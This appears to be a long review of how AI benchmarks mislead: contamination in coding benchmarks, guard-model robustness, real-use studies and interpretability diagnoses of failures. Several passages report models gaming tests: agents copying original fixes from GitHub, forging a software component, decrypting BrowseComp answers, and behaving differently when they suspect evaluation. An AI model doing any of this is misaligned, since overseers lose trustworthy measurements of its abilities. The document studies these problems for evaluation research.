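The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data for text from the benchmark, such as any run of 13 words that also occurs in a test question. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations, from which a model can learn the answer just as well. It can also raise false alarms, for example when the training data contain a reading passage but none of the benchmark's questions about it. Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they check whether the questions are on the public web, as Balepur and colleagues did for TruthfulQA.

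Even with access to the pretraining data, it is hard to tell how much the overlap helped. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their pretraining data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference, but problems that turn up often in public code also tend to be standard ones, so the models might have done better on them anyway.

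### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Another approach is to try to get a model to reproduce answers it could know only from training. Its best-known use contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, which had been the standard test of AI coding.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes each task from an issue (a bug report or request) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

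In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

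- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail that the issue did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so many correct patches failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One issue described a single bug, but the original fix had dealt with three and the tests covered them all.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

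These percentages apply to hard tasks that OpenAI picked out, and the rest of the benchmark is probably sounder. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. If the others are all fair, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best model was already at 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was on flawed tasks, where remembering the original fix helps a great deal.

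OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly request. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Release notes contain this kind of fact, so a model trained on them can gain an unfair advantage even if its training data contain no copy of the benchmark.

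To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the issue, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced details of some fixes or issues.

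The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and wrote out the issue and the fix, including the line numbers and the corrected pattern for valid usernames. That is hard to explain without memorisation. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and proposed returning early if either the username or the password is missing. A competent programmer could have guessed most of that from the hint.

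Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The original fix deleted those lines, so any model attempting the task would receive them. The model had clearly memorised some of Astropy, but it may have remembered the old code better than the fix.

OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks showed strong contamination. The audit therefore shows that models had memorised some answers, but not how much of the 80.9% is due to memorisation. A failure to elicit an answer would not have ruled out contamination either, because training on a solution can help a model that cannot recite it.

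### Disguising familiar code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect. They first ran their own memory test, revealing each issue to a model piece by piece while human experts looked for correct details in the model's output that were not yet in the prompt. Every model they tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure is loose because it includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knew the project well might also guess.

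They then disguised each project with software that renamed its files, functions and other internal parts. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software also rearranged the relevant files, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. It translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the usual tests still worked.

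| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three of the models. New names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. Most of the agents' extra work was navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

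Strange names might make any code harder to work with, whether or not a model has memorised the answers. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is only limited evidence that strange names do no harm by themselves. The disguise had reduced the model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and the same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide in a sample of this size.

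The number of actions the model took is more informative. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, which suggests that the model had relied on knowing the older projects. But it could know a project without having memorised the fixes. An engineer with years of Django experience would also slow down if someone renamed all its parts. The drops of 6 to 14 points are therefore best read as the effect of familiarity in general, and memorised fixes account for an unknown part of them. The distinction matters less to a company that wants a model to work on its private code, since the model will neither know that code nor have memorised fixes for it.

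### How SWE-bench Pro has fared

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. According to Scale Labs, the two best models scored about 23% on it at first, when most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix for a Pro task.

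OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

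If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passed 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%.

Models had also passed some tasks by looking up the answer during the test. A coding agent can run commands, so it may be able to find the original fix on GitHub, where many projects publish their code, or in the history of changes stored with the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from these histories.

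Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The model could apparently solve about two-thirds of them without copying, but its score had counted all 351.

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. In the revised benchmark, an agent can connect only to its own model, and each patch is graded on a clean copy of the software. The clean copy was necessary because some agents that could not download a software component had forged one. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest system they tested scored 87.2%. Most of the leading models' earlier failures were therefore probably due to flaws in the benchmark.

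A model can still recall a fix when the network is blocked, and all the fixes are older than the models. Ganhotra points out that developers have acknowledged this in footnotes. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said when it launched Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the problems.

The repairs provide some evidence that the models do more than remember. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instruction led agents to report "Sample.app", and every configuration that Dan and colleagues tried failed. After they added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems passed. A model that had memorised the original fix would have had a good chance of passing the first time, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. The same pattern was common among the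 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration had failed 18 of them before the repairs, and afterwards all the frontier systems solved 15.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 expert-checked problems from private code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Neither is among the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

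### New questions for an old test

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by writing new questions in the style of an old benchmark and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new set, GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old one. The leading models of the time scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. They may well have trained on GSM8K questions too, but they had also learned to solve problems of that kind.

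A model that does equally well on the old and new questions doesn't depend on memorised answers, but it has still been tested only on in-distribution questions. If the new questions differ from the old ones in style or difficulty, a lower score on them may be unrelated to contamination.

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot and block harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may be responsible, but accepts that the gap could also reflect a distribution shift.

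About 500 of the public prompts are harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the new ones (7%). A guard model that blocks very little will therefore do much better on the public set, because it gets nearly all the harmless prompts right. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate its accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

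| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points disappears, because it blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but the harmful prompts in the two sets also differ in kind. A typical public prompt asks outright for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young wrote the new prompts to hide their purpose behind a plausible professional reason, and it is debatable whether a guard model should block all of them.

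Qwen3Guard therefore generalizes poorly from blunt requests to disguised ones. This is expected under a distribution shift, whether or not its training data included the public prompts. New prompts as blunt as the public ones would have been a better test for contamination.

### Private benchmarks

Some benchmark builders keep their questions private. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. If leaks were the main reason that scores rise, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly.

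They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and close to 0 when it is large. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

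That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the best model scores 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%, their method gives an index of 0.79, while the usual formula gives less than 0.001. The index's ranking of the benchmarks changes much less, so the choice is less of a problem for comparing public benchmarks with private ones.

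The small number of private benchmarks, only four of the 60, is a bigger problem for that comparison, because the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The index also cannot detect leaks, since the top five models would score close together whether they had all memorised the answers or all mastered the task. The result does suggest that secrecy won't keep a benchmark useful for long, because models can improve at a task without access to the questions. But it doesn't show that contamination is harmless, and a score on private questions is still easier to trust.

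### Problems that nobody had solved

Leaked answers cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version, and *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the work. The next month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n²·²⁵ operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so a model that only repeated what experts had written would probably have given the wrong answer.

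These results show that language models do more than recall their training data. The models may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians usually do, but nobody had combined them that way before.

We can't tell from the proofs how often the models fail, because developers choose which results to announce. A model that attempts a hundred open problems and solves one has still made a discovery. It can also try each problem many times and needs to succeed only once, so the announced proofs reflect pass@k with a large and usually unknown k.

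Estimating a failure rate requires choosing the problems in advance and counting every result. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this with research problems from specialists in many fields. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on the round that ended in June 2026. Experts met for two days to grade the answers to ten problems, and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. A few proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

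ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. The systems were especially good at finding obscure results in the literature and at persisting with familiar methods. In one case, a system completed an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but considered too tedious. The systems also produced a lot of wrong material that the experts had to sort through.

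With ten problems, the margin of error on the best score is about 30 points either way, and a lead of two problems could easily be due to chance. Models have also improved since June. Still, the best system failed at least three of the ten problems, and a list of solved conjectures leaves out such failures.

Forecasting tournaments also count failures, and nobody can leak the answers because the events have not happened yet. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025. Memorised answers cannot explain why the gap narrowed. However, many of the questions may resemble ones about earlier events, so the result is better evidence of how AI systems predict unseen answers than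 of how they handle unfamiliar kinds of question.

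## Evidence from real use

Unsolved problems and forecasting questions are new, but the model still gets a complete question, and there is an agreed way to mark the answer. In everyday use, people decide what to tell the model and what to do with its reply, and they often want things that no marking scheme covers. A model with a high benchmark score can then disappoint because its inputs are unfamiliar, because the user cares about something the benchmark left out, or because the user makes a mistake. Only the first is strictly a failure to generalize, so it matters which of these a study measures.

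### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared models answering medical questions alone with members of the public using the same models. They ran the randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK in late 2024. They released a preprint in April 2025 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

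Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and health websites. Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

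| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or about 69% on average. Of the 60 or more points between 94.9% and 34.5%, about 26 were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 because the model mentioned one but the user left it out of the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant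 ones.

The 60-point gap probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and a model asked for all relevant conditions may well list more than 1.33 conditions. For the course of action, which allowed only one choice, the gap was about 12 points and was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the most alarming case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o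 told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency between similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, so it is hard to say whether the error belongs to the user who omitted it or the model that didn't ask.

The researchers also checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted these results. First, they gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Scores on these were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Second, they had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named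 a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and how often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the difference in level is clear.

Since the models and scenarios stayed the same, the trial isolates the effect of putting a person between the problem and the model. That effect includes people's errors and the models' failure to ask about or emphasise what mattered. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that they do.

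### Patches that pass the tests

Besides a patch that passes SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests, the maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that others can read and that follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.)

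METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

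The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore expresses every result as a percentage of what human patches achieved. Its averages imply that, out of 100 tasks, the models passed the tests on roughly 57 and wrote a patch that the maintainers would accept on roughly 22, so the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Dividing 22 by 0.68 to adjust for the human acceptance rate gives about 33. METR's main result is the gap of 24 percentage points between 57 and this adjusted figure.

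The 68% comes from 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap would remain across that range, from about 17 points if the true figure were 55% to about 30 if it were 81%.

Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke code elsewhere or passed the tests without fixing the problem. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but this result depends on the choice of models.

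METR's study isolates the effect of goals that the benchmark did not score. The maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests, so neither unfamiliar inputs nor careless users can explain the gap. If anything, the inputs were too familiar, since OpenAI's audit found that models had memorised some of the benchmark's fixes.

The 24-point difference measures how far a test score overstates the share of patches that are ready to use as they are. It does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

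### A port of half a million lines

The original human-written patches for the tasks in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. In May 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote all 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used the model to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

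Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files before moving on to the other 1,445. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults in it. Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to undo each other's work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. He mostly corrected the process in this way instead of editing the code by hand.

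After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, without skipping or deleting any. The tests made about 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though even that may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate for a rewrite can turn into more than two years, because programmers keep adding features to the old version that must then be added to the new one.

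The new version also worked in real use. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. He concluded that the Rust port was already running on millions of devices.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed (things that worked before the port but not after it), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line in Bun added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the whole line always runs. In Rust, the equivalent line runs in the version that programmers use for debugging, but the compiler removes it from the version that users receive, so the file was never added to the list in that version.

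This success is not directly comparable to METR's result. The model was newer, and the old program and its tests gave an unusually exact definition of success. Claude could also try again whenever a test failed. Sumner set aside some of what maintainers normally ask for. He wanted Rust that closely resembled the original Zig, and left his team to make the code more natural after the release. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks.

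The port shows that success on short benchmark tasks can carry over to a job thousands of times larger, at least when the tests are thorough and an expert supervises. As with the announced proofs, though, one published success can't show how often such jobs succeed, and Sumner works for the company that sells the model he used.

### How unfamiliar the inputs were

METR's review and the Bun port are both weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because they started from public code that the models had probably trained on. The medical trial is better evidence because doctors wrote its scenarios from scratch, so the models could not have memorised the answers. On their own, the models still named a relevant condition almost every time. But although the wording was new, the scenarios described common illnesses in everyday language, and Bean and colleagues accept that rare conditions or unusual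 symptoms might give different results.

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs in real use, a study would need to change only the inputs and keep the users and the standard of success the same. For example, the same lawyers could use a model on a common type of contract and on a rare one, and the same partner could judge both. The partner would also need to judge work the lawyers did on both types without the model, since rare contracts may be harder. None of the three studies does anything like this, so they can't show how much of the disappointment with AI tools is due to distribution shift.

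### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that exactly copied real inputs and goals might mislead if the model could detect that it was a test. In late 2026, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026) reported that recent models often suspect they are being evaluated. If this suspicion changes a model's behaviour, its test results may not show how it behaves with users.

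Recognising a benchmark can raise or lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers. That would raise its score without any improvement at searching.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite when they compared safety tests with real use at OpenAI. They studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the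 stated purpose was right or wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also stated a wrong purpose most often.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate the release of a new model. This should make the inputs more representative and leave fewer signs that they are part of a test. The method is less suited to finding the kind of failure that dominated the medical trial, because a recorded conversation doesn't show what the user would have done with the new model's advice.

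## Tracing individual failures to their internal causes

Even realistic tests seldom show why a model got an answer wrong. Sometimes the errors alone reveal the cause, as with the addition model that ignored the thousands digit, but that model followed a simple rule every time. For most failures, researchers have to examine the computations that led to the answer.

### How a diagnosis works

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that answers without writing out any steps has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. If the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to recall one of the facts, or it may have known both but failed to connect them.

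Researchers start by looking for the intermediate result. They often use the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into word probabilities as if those activations came from the last layer. If "John Lennon" ranks highest at some layer, the model has probably recalled the performer by that layer.

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so researchers next test the explanation by changing the activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two questions, copy the activations at one place in the model from one run into the other, and let the model finish. If activations from a question about another song change the answer to the spouse of that song's performer, the model was using them to look up the spouse. If the answer stays the same, either the explanation is wrong or the model can also get the answer another way. The most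 demanding test is whether a change aimed at the supposed cause corrects the wrong answers without altering the right ones.

### Facts that a model cannot combine

The most thoroughly studied case is a failure to combine facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They also trained it on combinations such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which leave out the intermediate name. The combinations used only 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 5% only individually.

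The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it never got more than 9.2% of new combinations of the familiar 95% right. After researchers trained it for about 50 times as long, it got almost all of them right, a delayed improvement called grokking. It still scored zero on combinations of the other 5% after 2 million steps.

The logit lens and patching revealed how the model handles "Barack, wife, born":

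1. Layers 0 to 5 look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the activations at the position of "wife" represent Michelle, and those at "born" still represent the question about birth.
2. Layers 5 to 8 use "Michelle" and "born" to look up 1964.

Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the model needs two copies of Michelle's birth year: one in the lower layers for answering direct questions, and one in the upper layers for use after it has found Michelle. Training favors storing the upper copy only if some training combination needs it, and none did for the 5%. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on these combinations the activations at layer 5 still represented the right intermediate entity and the right question, so the model had completed the first look-up and the failure came later.

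The same kind of model succeeded at comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained it on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on statements about which of two entities was younger or older. They left 10% of the facts out of the training comparisons, and the model still learned to use them. Layers 0 to 5 look up both ages in parallel, each at its entity's position. Separately, by layer 7, the model prepares the possible answers ("younger", "older" or "contemporary") at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the ages and select an answer. Neither look-up depends on the other, so the model needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers. In a harder version, where the model had to work out some of the ages from other comparisons, it scored 99.3% and had learned the same procedure.

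Both tasks require two facts that the model knows, so its scores on single facts could not have shown which task it would fail. The internal explanation also suggested a repair: if the upper layers reused the lower layers' weights, every fact would be available in both. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share weights with the first four, and the model began to answer combinations of facts from the 5%, though it learned these much more slowly than the familiar combinations. Kohli and colleagues later confirmed that running the same four layers at least twice produces this ability, while an ordinary eight-layer model still scores zero however long it trains.

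### How later work revised the explanation

If the lower layers store every fact, an unfamiliar fact should cause errors only when the model needs it for the second look-up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each case separately. In the table, a familiar fact is one that appeared in training combinations.

| Fact for the first look-up | Fact for the second look-up | Standard transformer | Transformer with shared weights |
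| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Familiar | Perfect | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Near chance | 97% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Near chance | 84% |

The standard transformer failed where the explanation implies it should. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same pattern for chains of three facts, where every fact after the first had to be familiar. Sharing weights also helped, though less, on sentences built from Wikidata, where accuracy was 79% when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 66% when both were.

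Zhang and colleagues describe the cause slightly differently. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, so its upper layers are trained only to pass it on, not to use one entity to look up another. In support of this, a linear formula predicted the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for combinations. Training the upper layers on the unfamiliar facts, in the form of activations, repaired many of the failures. But this would also help if the upper layers simply lacked the facts, so it doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

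Sharing weights between layers is not always enough for a transformer to combine unfamiliar facts. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the unfamiliar facts concerned a separate set of 500 entities. A transformer that ran the same layers twice got only 8.3% of the combinations of these facts right. It could recall each fact on its own in one pass, and after that pass the logit lens gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost 1. But the entity was represented in the wrong format. Its activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 (1 would mean the same direction) with the vector that represents the entity when its name appears in a question.

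Between the two passes, Fu and colleagues then replaced the activations at that one position with a roughly equal mixture of the original activations and the entity's usual representation. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% without further training. This is strong evidence for their diagnosis, because a small, specific change repaired almost every failure. It also means the earlier explanation was incomplete, even though the repair it suggested had worked.

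All these models were small, and it is less clear how much the results explain about large ones. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can combine two facts only if it also trains on examples that map the shared entity to itself. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds signs that large models learn this mapping during ordinary pretraining, which may be why they can combine some facts. A large model can also write down the intermediate name, which turns the problem into two simple questions.

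### Designing an input that should fail

In the work on combining facts, researchers knew about the failure before they explained it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) instead studied something that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does well, and used what they learned to construct inputs on which it should fail.

The task is to continue text with a fixed line width, as in many old emails and scanned documents. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit. People can see how much room is left, but the model receives only tokens, with no indication of their length or of the line width. It works out where to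 break the line in roughly four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line. They use the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. Other heads measure the earlier lines in a similar way, from one line break to the next.
3. Further heads compare the current count with the line width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.
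4. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the likely next word determine whether a line break becomes more probable.

Interventions supported this account. The character count occupies a small subspace of the activations, with about six dimensions. Deleting that subspace made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activations in it with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

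Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from each line break to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to code, they instead attend to the symbols "@@", which mark where restarting the count can make sense. This suggested that "@@" would also draw the heads' attention away from line breaks in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

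When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line lengths, the heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@". The model had previously given the newline a probability of 79%, but it no longer predicted it reliably.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, they tried 180 pairs in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately, and it usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these were symbols used in code or as separators. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more. "@@" also led the model to wrong answers in a more explicit task, identifying the shorter of two pieces of text.

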